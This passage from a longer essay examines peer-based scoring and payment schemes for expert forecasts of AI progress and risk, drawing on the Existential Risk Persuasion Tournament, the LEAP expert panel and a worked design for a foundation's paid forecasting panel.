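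A score based on one pair of experts is unreliable when there are few questions. If two experts agree on 80% of 20 questions, the margin of error on that 80% is about 18 percentage points, nearly as large as the pair's score of 0.20. Comparing each expert with many colleagues reduces the noise, but only if the colleagues make different mistakes.

### Surrogate scoring rules

Surrogate scoring rules use other people's answers to estimate the score that a forecaster would have received from the real outcome. For each question, the sponsor draws a yes or a no, with the chance of a yes equal to the average forecast of the other experts. This stand-in for the outcome is sometimes wrong. Let $e_0$ be the chance that it is yes when the truth is no, and $e_1$ the chance that it is no when the truth is yes. If $S(p,y)$ is the ordinary score for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$, the corrected score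 when the stand-in is $z$ is

$$\frac{(1-e_{1-z})\,S(p,z)-e_z\,S(p,1-z)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

Suppose $e_0$ is 20% and $e_1$ is 30%, and an expert forecasts 80%. Her Brier penalty would be 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. The formula gives her a penalty of −0.32, which is a bonus, if the stand-in is yes, and 0.88 if it is no. If the event will in fact happen, the stand-in is yes 70% of the time, and her average penalty is

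$$0.7\times(-0.32)+0.3\times0.88=0.04.$$

If it will not happen, her average penalty is also the correct 0.64. The corrections cancel out only on average, so a sponsor needs many questions before the scores are informative.

The sponsor also has to estimate the error rates without knowing the truth. Wang and colleagues do this by drawing the answers of three other people on each question and counting how often one, two or all three say yes. If $\pi$ is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, these frequencies should be

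$$c_n=\pi(1-e_1)^n+(1-\pi)e_0^n,\qquad n=1,2,3.$$

That gives three equations for three unknowns. If the true answer is yes to half of the questions in the example, the frequencies are 45%, 26.5% and 17.6%. Solving the equations with these frequencies recovers the error rates of 20% and 30%. The equations also have a second solution, in which people are usually wrong, but the method rules it out by assuming that people do better than chance.

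The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent given the true answer. If everyone instead reads yes or no off the same chart, all three people say yes together as often as any one of them does. The equations then give error rates of zero, even if the chart is wrong on 40% of the questions, and the sponsor would score everyone as if the chart were always right.

Liu and Helmbold suggest using scores of this kind for long-run forecasting, and they show that a sponsor can also estimate the error rate from a limited number of known outcomes. A sponsor of AI forecasts could get those outcomes from questions about the coming year. It would then be assuming that its experts are wrong about 2040 as often as they are about next year, which seems optimistic.

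### A test on 14 datasets

Wang and colleagues tested whether such scores improve a combined forecast. They scored forecasters in five ways, including correlated agreement, surrogate scoring and proxy scoring. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of people or the top ten people, whichever was more. Four of their datasets came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a 2018 tournament. The seven MIT datasets covered subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks, and their creators had looked for questions most people would get wrong.

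Selecting people by any of the five scores reduced the Brier score of the mean forecast by 21% to 24%, averaged over all 14 datasets. The choice of score made no clear difference. About half of the improvement came from two of the MIT datasets.

The comparison also looks different when the alternative is an average pushed away from 50%. The table gives each source's average Brier score, halved to match the earlier scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

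| Source | Mean of everyone | Everyone's average, pushed away from 50% | Mean of the top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041–0.044 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079–0.088 |
| MIT | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160–0.172 |

Pushing the average forecast away from 50% worked at least as well as selecting people on the two tournaments, where the majority was right about 90% of the time, and it needed no scores. But on the MIT questions, the same adjustment made the forecasts worse than answering 50% to everything. The main argument for peer scores is therefore that they did reasonably well on both kinds of question. This matters because a sponsor asking about AI in 2040 does not know which kind it is asking.

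Even selection by peer scores failed on some questions that misled the majority. In one MIT dataset, 20 people answered 90 questions, and the majority was right on 62% of them. Selection by any of the five scores produced worse forecasts than the plain mean, and worse than answering 50% every time. A panel of AI experts could easily have as few as 20 people.

The number of questions also matters. Wang and colleagues dropped forecasters with fewer than 15 forecasts and questions with fewer than ten answers. In their experience, 20 to 30 questions are enough to estimate a person's accuracy. They suspect that selection helped little in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition because forecasters averaged fewer than 40 forecasts each. However, forecasters in one year of the Good Judgment Project also averaged just under 40, and selection helped a lot. Even 20 careful forecasts about the 2030s are a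 lot of work for a busy specialist.

Lehmann objects to tests that apply peer-based scores to old forecasts, because the forecasters were originally rewarded for real accuracy. This is a strong objection to using such tests as evidence for peer-based payment. It is weaker when a sponsor pays a flat fee and uses the scores only to choose whose forecasts to average, because the experts then can't earn more by scoring higher. But experts paid a flat fee may forecast less carefully than they would in a tournament, and an expert who wants to influence policy might still try to raise her score.

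### An informed minority facing a shared error

Suppose a sponsor asks 30 experts whether AI systems will handle untidy, month-long research projects by 2030, and the true answer is no. Twenty-four extrapolate from the published charts and give a probability of 80%. The other six have watched systems fail on such projects and say 20%. The median forecast is 80% and the mean is 68%.

If the 24 do not know that the others disagree, they expect an average of about 80%. The six know that they are unusual and expect 70%. The mean guess is then 78%, so the minimal pivot gives 58% and the neutral pivot gives 48%. Both pivots move the forecast in the right direction, but neither reaches the minority's 20%. The surprisingly popular rule would select "no", because only the six expected more than a few people to give that answer.

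But AI experts argue in public, so the majority may well know about the skeptics and overestimate their number. If the 24 expect an average of 60%, the mean guess is 62%, and the neutral pivot moves the forecast back up to 80%. The minority's evidence is just as good as before, but the majority now expects the disagreement. These methods also can't distinguish a well-informed minority from a misled one, because six experts who had all seen the same faulty test would give the same answers.

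Scoring people over many questions can make matters worse. Suppose the 24 always follow the charts, which are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, while each of the six is right on 80% and their mistakes are independent. If yes and no are equally common, correlated agreement gives the 24 an average score of 0.41 and the six an average of 0.08. The sponsor would then average the forecasts of the ten top scorers, who all belong to the less accurate group. If the 24 were still right 60% of the time but made independent mistakes, their average score would be 0.03, and the six would score higher.

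Wang and colleagues warn against relying on peer scores when forecasters discuss the questions beforehand, or when the forecasters are computer models trained on similar data. AI experts who all read the same charts raise the same problem. As short-run questions settle, a sponsor can replace some of the peer scores with scores based on outcomes, as full accuracy scoring does, but forecasts based on those charts may be right about next year and still wrong about 2040. If six members of a panel of 30 disagree with the rest, the sponsor can ask them what they have seen and show their evidence to the other 24 before anyone gives a final forecast.

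## Peer-based payment in studies of AI forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together for four months to debate threats to humanity, and paid them partly for predicting each other's forecasts. This Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the main case so far of peer-based payment on long-run AI questions. Some of its shorter-run forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, and they include a clear example of shared error about AI progress. The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. It pays them for accuracy and may later use peer-based payment where no outcome is available.

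### How the tournament paid people

In March 2022, Karger and colleagues argued for using reciprocal scoring on questions about existential risk. They said that even a modest gain in knowledge, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, could be expected to save an enormous number of lives. The tournament started that June. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. (Her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers may be swapped.) The participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons with teammates.

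Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction. Participants could earn it by persuading others, guessing what other participants would say, and correctly predicting steps toward a catastrophe, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

For years after 2030, each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and the superforecasters would forecast. Her reciprocal score depended on how accurate these predictions were, so the other participants were the reference panel. In the 2021 experiment, people were instead scored against superforecasters who could win prizes of their own for being right.

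Asking experts for both their own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts solves one problem with reciprocal scoring. Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and expects superforecasters to say 0.4%. If she could give only one number and were paid for matching the superforecasters, she would say 0.4%, and the organizers would not learn what she believed. In the XPT, she could give both numbers honestly.

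Reciprocal scoring pays experts for predicting other people's forecasts, so it doesn't directly reward the forecast the sponsor cares about, which is the expert's own. A week of reading about AI risk might move an expert from 3% to 1%, but she would earn nothing for it unless it also improved her guesses about other people. Hadshar calls the results the first incentivized public forecasts of existential risk from AI by superforecasters. Prizes for good written reasons and rewards for persuasion did give participants some incentive to think carefully. But reciprocal scoring didn't directly reward their own long-run forecasts, so in that respect those forecasts were closer to answers given for a flat fee.

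### The forecasts of AI risk

Extinction again meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for AI. Its last two rows cover the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | People | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
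| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 29–30 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| AI experts best at predicting others | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but reciprocal scoring did not cover the 2030 forecasts. Paying for the 2030 forecasts based on the outcome would have rewarded everyone for answering zero, as in the example of the bankrupt firm.

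In the teams' written summaries, participants who thought the risk was low argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who thought the risk was high pointed to the many possible methods, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The two groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and AI experts put it at 6%, both assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

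The question format may have distorted the forecasts. When the researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages, the estimates were six orders of magnitude lower, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that tournament participants were probably less susceptible. That seems right, since many of the experts had thought about these questions for years. But if percentages raised everyone's estimates, reciprocal scoring could not detect the error, because everyone would share it.

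### What four months of argument changed

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially shifted the other's views.

This casts doubt on the common prior that many peer-based schemes assume, since people who share both a prior and all their evidence should end up agreeing. The XPT participants had four months to share their evidence and a financial incentive to do so persuasively. Some may have held evidence they could not disclose, but different priors are a likelier explanation for most of the gap. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which private evidence about AI would not explain.

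A more mundane possibility is that participants didn't engage with each other enough. According to figures quoted under the announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten their reasoning. The same person described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed, which comment threads did not allow.

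The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. This makes weak engagement a less convincing explanation for the XPT result, though participants chosen for their disagreement may have been unusually hard to persuade.

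The study also gives little reason to hope that short-run questions can settle long-run disagreements. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views together, and they expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the skeptics gave 90%. The two groups also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30% respectively. Much of the disagreement was about when the danger would come, and events before 2030 provide little evidence about whether it will come in 2080 or 2600.

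### Who predicted the others best

Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, but superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come from familiarity rather than better judgment. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

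In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The gap was especially large among the AI experts. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% for all the AI experts and 0.24% for the best predictors among them. If people who are better at predicting their peers are also better at predicting the distant future, this is a reason to give the lower estimates more weight.

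It could also arise because most people assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose one participant believes 10% and guesses that superforecasters will say 5%, while another believes 0.1% and guesses 0.2%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the second participant gets a much better score, although neither has shown any knowledge of AI. This can't fully explain the result, because the best-scoring superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, well below their own group's. They seem to have known that their colleagues were more worried than they were. The corresponding figure for experts comes from only five people and could easily be due to chance.

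Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who predict their peers well are also more accurate on short-run questions, but that nobody knows whether this extends to long-run ones. The XPT will eventually supply better evidence, since the same people made both kinds of forecast.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

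| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen. These four results are also closer to one surprise than to four, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. But nearly everybody was surprised in the same direction, including people who studied AI for a living and had just spent months discussing it.

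Peer-based payment would have rewarded such an error on the olympiad question. Suppose two forecasters competing for the 500-dollar Brier prize had said 2.3% and 40%. Scoring them against the superforecasters' figure would have paid the first the full 500 dollars and the second 429. Scoring them against the outcome would have paid the first 23 dollars and the second 320.

Using superforecasters as the reference panel, as is usually recommended, would have made the experts' forecasts worse. If an expert believed 8.6%, knew that the superforecasters would say 2.3%, and had nine-tenths of her payment depend on matching them, she would have done best to report 2.9%. The experts had foreseen more of what was coming than the superforecasters had, and the payment would have removed nearly all of that information from their answers.

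However, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts over all the settled questions, so they were not a worse reference panel in general. Even the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On climate technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples, as in the AI ones, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A sponsor comparing the two groups'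 forecasts in 2022 could not have known which group to trust on which subject.

Participants were 1.82 standard deviations more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to match the formulas and perhaps to beat the no-change one. Paying participants a flat fee and taking the median would have produced this improvement too, unless people paid that way are much less careful.

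The correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and views about the long run were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of the participants and the least accurate quarter gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100. So a sponsor who picked the best short-run forecasters from this tournament would have got more accurate forecasts for the next year but no help in choosing between the long-run estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Thirty-eight questions may be too few, or too remote from questions about extinction, to reveal a link.

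The institute does not report in its summary whether people with good reciprocal scores were more accurate on the 38 questions. That comparison would matter more to a sponsor considering peer-based payment than the one between experts and superforecasters. If people who predicted their peers well were no more accurate than the rest, there would be little reason to give extra weight to their lower estimates of risk.

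The next large batch of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. As with the benchmark that had two valid scores, forecasters are predicting a judge's verdict, in this case Bostrom's.

### A standing panel of AI experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has surveyed AI specialists roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered at least in part. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and people working in the AI industry or on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

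An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year receives $2,000, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each, so the fee comes to roughly $227 an hour. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey but spent 90 minutes on it, and they also wrote longer explanations. Evidently the size of the fee isn't what decides how hard people work. (The survey software stops counting when someone leaves the page, so experts who looked things up elsewhere spent more time than this.)

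On top of the fee, panel members can win prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the institute keeps secret, to prevent members from writing to the test. The accuracy prizes use the Brier score for probabilities. For ranges, LEAP asks for a figure that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance and a third with a 75% chance. If $q$ is the figure for probability $\tau$ and $x$ is the outcome, the penalty is

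$$\tau(x-q)\ \text{ if } x\ge q,\qquad (1-\tau)(q-x)\ \text{ if } x<q.$$

Raising $q$ by one unit reduces the forecaster's penalty by $\tau$ if the outcome is higher and increases it by $1-\tau$ if it is lower. The expected reduction and increase are equal when she believes there is a $\tau$ chance that the outcome is lower than $q$, which is the $q$ she was asked to report. This avoids the flaw in the 2021 experiment, whose measure rewarded people for giving ranges that were too narrow. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that honest reporting may still not pay best if the prizes go mainly to top performers.

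Peer-based payment is so far mostly a plan. LEAP settles questions with reliable data where they exist. Otherwise, it will ask panel members on the due date for their best estimate of the true value, and it expects to reward those estimates with a peer-based scheme. If it cannot wait until the due date, it may score members directly against each other's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues mention reciprocal scoring and choice-matching as candidates, and the institute is running experiments to choose between such schemes. The first three surveys did not use direct peer scoring.

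Some features of the panel would limit what any payment could achieve. People at the leading AI companies made up 18% of those the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. Correcting for this by reweighting the answers barely changed the results, but reweighting can only give more weight to the company employees who did take part. Several members also skip questions on which they have inside information. If Maya were on the panel, she might skip the question her company's internal trial had taught her something about. Skipping it may be the only proper choice for an employee with confidential knowledge, and no prize for accuracy or agreement would change that.

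The survey itself can also cause shared errors. LEAP asked what share of American work hours people would do with the help of generative AI in 2030, and told everyone that the current figure was 2%, based on an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%. If members had reasoned that use would grow ninefold, correcting the starting point would have raised their forecasts from 18% to about 37%. Perhaps few of them reasoned that way, but those who did would all have made the same mistake.

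### Questions that the panel itself will settle

LEAP handles broad concepts in an unusual way, by asking members to forecast what the panel will say later. In one question, LEAP describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and members forecast what percentage of the panel will then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

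Such answers are easy to misread. The institute first reported the 23% as the experts' probability that progress would be rapid. It corrected the wording after a reader objected that the survey had not asked for a probability, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Two members with very different beliefs should both answer 23%. One might be certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid", and so see no chance that most of them will. The other might think the whole panel will agree in 2030, with a 23% chance that it agrees on "rapid".

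The question about artificial general intelligence is settled similarly, by whether most panel members agree that it exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 figure depends on that assumption, a forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% only at some later date.

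A vote is a practical way to settle a question whose terms people may still be disputing decades from now. It also makes the forecast a prediction about peers. An expert who believes that AI will meet the definition in 2035, but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2045, would honestly answer 2045. As in a chain of forecasts, though, the colleagues she is predicting will have seen more evidence by the time they vote.

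Members also have a stake in the outcome they vote on, because those who forecast an early date would gain if the panel declared early that artificial general intelligence exists. One vote among several hundred rarely matters, but everyone who forecast an early date would have the same incentive. The money is too distant to tempt many people, though. The institute has committed to running the surveys for at least three years, and a 500-dollar prize paid in 2050 would be worth about 79 dollars in 2026 at the 8% discount rate used earlier, which would not pay for much research either.

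LEAP's record is still short because its earliest questions were not due to resolve until the end of 2025. Its panel already shows signs of the earlier tournament's error. In the first surveys, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take mathematicians hours or days, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, its report on the fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

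The four professions on the expert panel gave similar answers, and superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress. This agreement may not mean the forecasts are accurate, even though the professions have different training and read different literature. In the XPT, two groups with different backgrounds disagreed far more, and AI still surprised both in the same direction.

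### Surveys that pay only for taking part

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known earlier surveys of AI researchers. They invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to estimate when machines would reach various milestones. According to Murphy and colleagues, participants in the editions published in 2018 and 2024 received a flat fee for taking part.

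Comparing these surveys with LEAP or the XPT can't isolate the effect of payment, because too much else differs. LEAP also recruits economists and policy specialists, asks more precise questions, provides background data with each one and surveys the same people every month. XPT participants argued in teams for four months. If LEAP's experts gave later dates than Grace's respondents, the reason could be the prizes, the choice of experts, the wording or the year in which they answered. Murphy and colleagues justify their accuracy prizes with the 2021 experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, in which lay people forecast the coming weeks, so the evidence for paying AI experts this way comes from a much easier setting.

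The XPT shows that researchers can get specialists to predict each other's long-run forecasts, although half of the experts dropped out. It also shows that asking for these predictions separately lets people report beliefs they know to be unpopular. But neither the XPT nor LEAP randomly assigned some of its experts to answer the same questions for a flat fee alone, so the XPT cannot show whether peer-based payment made anyone more careful or changed any forecast of extinction.

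Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. But the study used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030, so the payment method changed along with the time horizon. The extreme forecasts may come from the lack of feedback, from a prize that did not depend on participants' own long-run forecasts, or from a sincere belief that the danger lies decades away. A group paid a flat fee for both short-run and long-run questions would have helped to separate the effect of the payment from the other two possible causes.

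## Setting up a paid panel of AI experts, and its limits

Suppose a foundation wants probabilities for 15 AI developments between 2030 and 2040, such as an AI system finishing a month-long research project without help by 2032. It recruits 40 experts and randomly divides them into two panels of 20 that do not communicate. Each expert receives a flat fee of $2,000 for about two days of work, plus a bonus on each question based on how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. This design follows the two-team version of reciprocal scoring, but several parts of it need changing.

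### How much the bonus is worth

On each question, the bonus is $400 minus $400 times the squared gap between the expert's answer and the other panel's median. An expert whose answer is 10 percentage points from that median loses $4, which she earns in about two minutes at her normal rate.

The bonus therefore gives an expert little financial reason to do research. If a day of reading brought her from 15 points off to 10 points off on every question, her total bonus would rise by $75, compared with the $1,000 she normally charges for a day. An expert who typed 50% fifteen times without reading the questions would collect at least $4,500 of the possible $6,000. So most of the bonus is effectively a second flat fee, and the foundation would spend about $235,000 on bonuses if experts were typically 15 points off.

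The foundation can strengthen the incentive for less money. Subtracting a fixed amount from the bonus doesn't change which answer earns the most, so it could pay $200 minus $4,000 times the squared gap. Being 10 points off would cost an expert $40, and the day of reading would earn an expert $750. If experts are typically 10 points off, they would earn $2,400 each in bonuses, or $96,000 in all.

With this formula, an expert whose forecast is off by more than 22 points owes money on that question. The foundation could deduct the money from her flat fee, but it could hardly bill her once the fee was gone, and she would then have nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

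The stronger bonus also penalizes dissenters more. Suppose an expert's forecasts are 40 points from the other panel's on five questions and 10 points away on the rest. Under the first formula, she earns $300 less than a colleague who is 10 points away on every question. The difference grows to $3,000 under the second, and that might well make her reconsider her honest answers on those five questions.

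### Prizes for the top few

Paying only the best forecasters is another way to strengthen the incentive. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a single large prize attracts people more than small payments to everyone. But an expert who wants to finish in the top three can sometimes improve her chances by giving an answer she doesn't believe.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) uses simulated tournaments to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by distorting her answers. In one, a forecaster who knew the true odds competed against 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she answered honestly, 16.2% if she distorted one answer and 17.3% if she distorted two. With about ten questions, distorting one answer helped her much less.

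Another of their simulations gives less reason to think that 15 questions are enough. In it, 35 forecasters answered ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters reached the top five most often when they took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled.

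These tournaments scored people against outcomes. An expert paid for matching the other panel's median would gamble on less extreme answers, because that median will rarely be 0% or 100%. She would also spend time working out what her rivals will enter. Witkowski and colleagues quote a competitor who built a model of this, and they count such effort as a loss to the organizer.

Top prizes also discourage people from sharing evidence, which would do more damage on this panel because reciprocal scoring relies on members pooling what they know. Sempere and Lawsen describe an AI progress tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with $50,000 in prizes. After a first round with few comments, the organizers required at least three from each participant. Five of the top ten forecasters on the platform's leaderboard commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten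 forecaster admitted to commenting less because sharing didn't benefit them.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, but it is hard to decide how many more. If a perfect match earns 100 tickets and the number falls with the squared gap, an expert who is 10 points off still gets 99. If only the best answers earn many tickets, experts are again tempted to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest keeping winners anonymous, since some people will gamble for the title of best forecaster however the organizer divides the money. The foundation does better to pay each expert for her own score, as the bonus does, so that helping a colleague on her panel doesn't reduce her own pay.

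### Two answers to every question

To protect dissenters, the foundation can ask each expert for two answers, her own probability and her prediction of the other panel's median, and pay the bonus only for the prediction. Karger and colleagues recommended asking for two answers in 2022, and the XPT did so. The panels also stop trying to predict each other's predictions, because nobody earns a bonus for moving her own probability toward anyone else's.

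As in the XPT, the bonus then doesn't reward experts for taking care over their own probabilities. The foundation can give them some reason to do so by holding back part of their pay until the outcomes are known. For example, it could set aside $100 per question for each expert and pay it out according to the Brier score. Each expert has to give a separate answer for each reward. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 20% and expects the other panel to say 60%. If she could give only one number, she would do best to say 59%, because the peer bonus is stronger than the accuracy payment.

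The reward doesn't have to be worth less because it is paid later. If the foundation invests the money and earns 8% a year, each $100 becomes $216 after ten years, which offsets the discount rate used earlier. But the experts have to trust that the foundation will still exist and that money will still matter to them.

Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell who didn't expect to care if a question resolved as "no" after five years. The foundation can avoid this problem by paying for each question on a fixed date.

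A panel that lets experts update their forecasts every year also has to be careful how it averages their scores. Some platforms averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question was open, which could reward forecasts the forecaster didn't believe. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes as a no after a year. An opening forecast of 74% had the best expected score, because the first two weeks made up the whole average if the event happened but only a small part of it if it didn't. They recommend giving a question that closes early proportionally less weight.

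The held-back money is still a weak incentive, because the expert who believes the probability is 20% expects to lose only $16 if she enters 60% as her own. But it is the only part of her pay that can reward her for being right when both panels are wrong.

### Copying the last survey

AI experts can look up similar experts' earlier answers, since LEAP and other surveys publish their medians. If a survey gave 40% and the other panel's median turned out to be 46%, copying the survey would cost an expert $1.44 under the first bonus and $14.40 under the stronger one. If all 15 questions were like this, ten minutes of copying would earn her $5,978 of a possible $6,000 under the first bonus, or $2,784 of a possible $3,000 under the stronger one.

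Forecasters on existing platforms face a similar temptation to copy the community's forecast. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by just entering the community's median. Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes a community's forecast slow to respond to news, because each new opinion is combined with many copies of the old one. A foundation that repeated its survey every year could mistake this slow response for a stable expert consensus.

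Karger and colleagues consider it critical that forecasters cannot know each other's starting views, and they warn that the scheme fails if people can take lazy shortcuts. Many experts, however, have already made their views on AI public.

The foundation can at least stop paying for copies. Let $m$ be the published median, $g$ the other panel's median and $f$ the expert's prediction of it. The bonus could then be

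$$4000\left[(m-g)^2-(f-g)^2\right].$$

An expert who copies the survey earns nothing. If the other panel moves from 40% to 60% and she predicted 55%, she earns $150. She can't influence the survey's error, so her best prediction is the same as before. The foundation saves money, which it can use to raise the multiplier. It can also write questions that no survey has asked, but then it can't compare answers over time, and experts can still guess the answers from similar questions.

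### Employees of AI companies

If 8% of the panelists were employees of leading AI companies, as on LEAP, that would be about three of the 40 experts. If paid only for matching others, an expert like Maya would hold back what she had learned from her company's internal trial, as derived earlier. With two answers per question, she can give 57% as her own probability and still predict that the other panel will say 40%.

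The remaining obstacle is her employer. If it forbids her to discuss the trial, it may also object to a forecast that hints at the result. The remedy Karger and colleagues propose, large teams that share information freely, would not help, because her teammates cannot read about the trial anywhere and she is not allowed to tell them about it.

With random assignment, there is a 23% chance that all three employees end up on the same panel, in which case the other panel's median would reflect none of their knowledge. The foundation could put two employees of the same company on opposite panels, but they could still compare answers.

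The foundation could ask the companies to let their employees answer in confidence, and it could publish only the panel's median. That would protect the employees, but three people's answers barely affect the median of 20. Publishing a separate median for the three would give readers more information but might reveal who had said what. Where inside knowledge matters most, the foundation may do better to negotiate access to the evidence itself, perhaps for one reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, Maya can skip the question. A larger bonus would only tempt her more to break her employer's rules.

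### Interests that outweigh the bonus

An expert who campaigns for an AI law or owns shares in an AI company may care much more about the published forecast than about the $16 she would lose by misreporting her probability. Lehmann gives the similar example of a policy adviser who shapes her answers to favor the decision she prefers.

Some people consider underestimating a catastrophic risk a much worse error than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues predict that those who think the danger is imminent will favor high estimates and insist that the estimates are sincere. Karger and colleagues would keep the scoring rule neutral and let policymakers decide afterwards which error is worse. That is a good way to keep the forecasts credible, but it doesn't give worried experts any new reason to report honestly.

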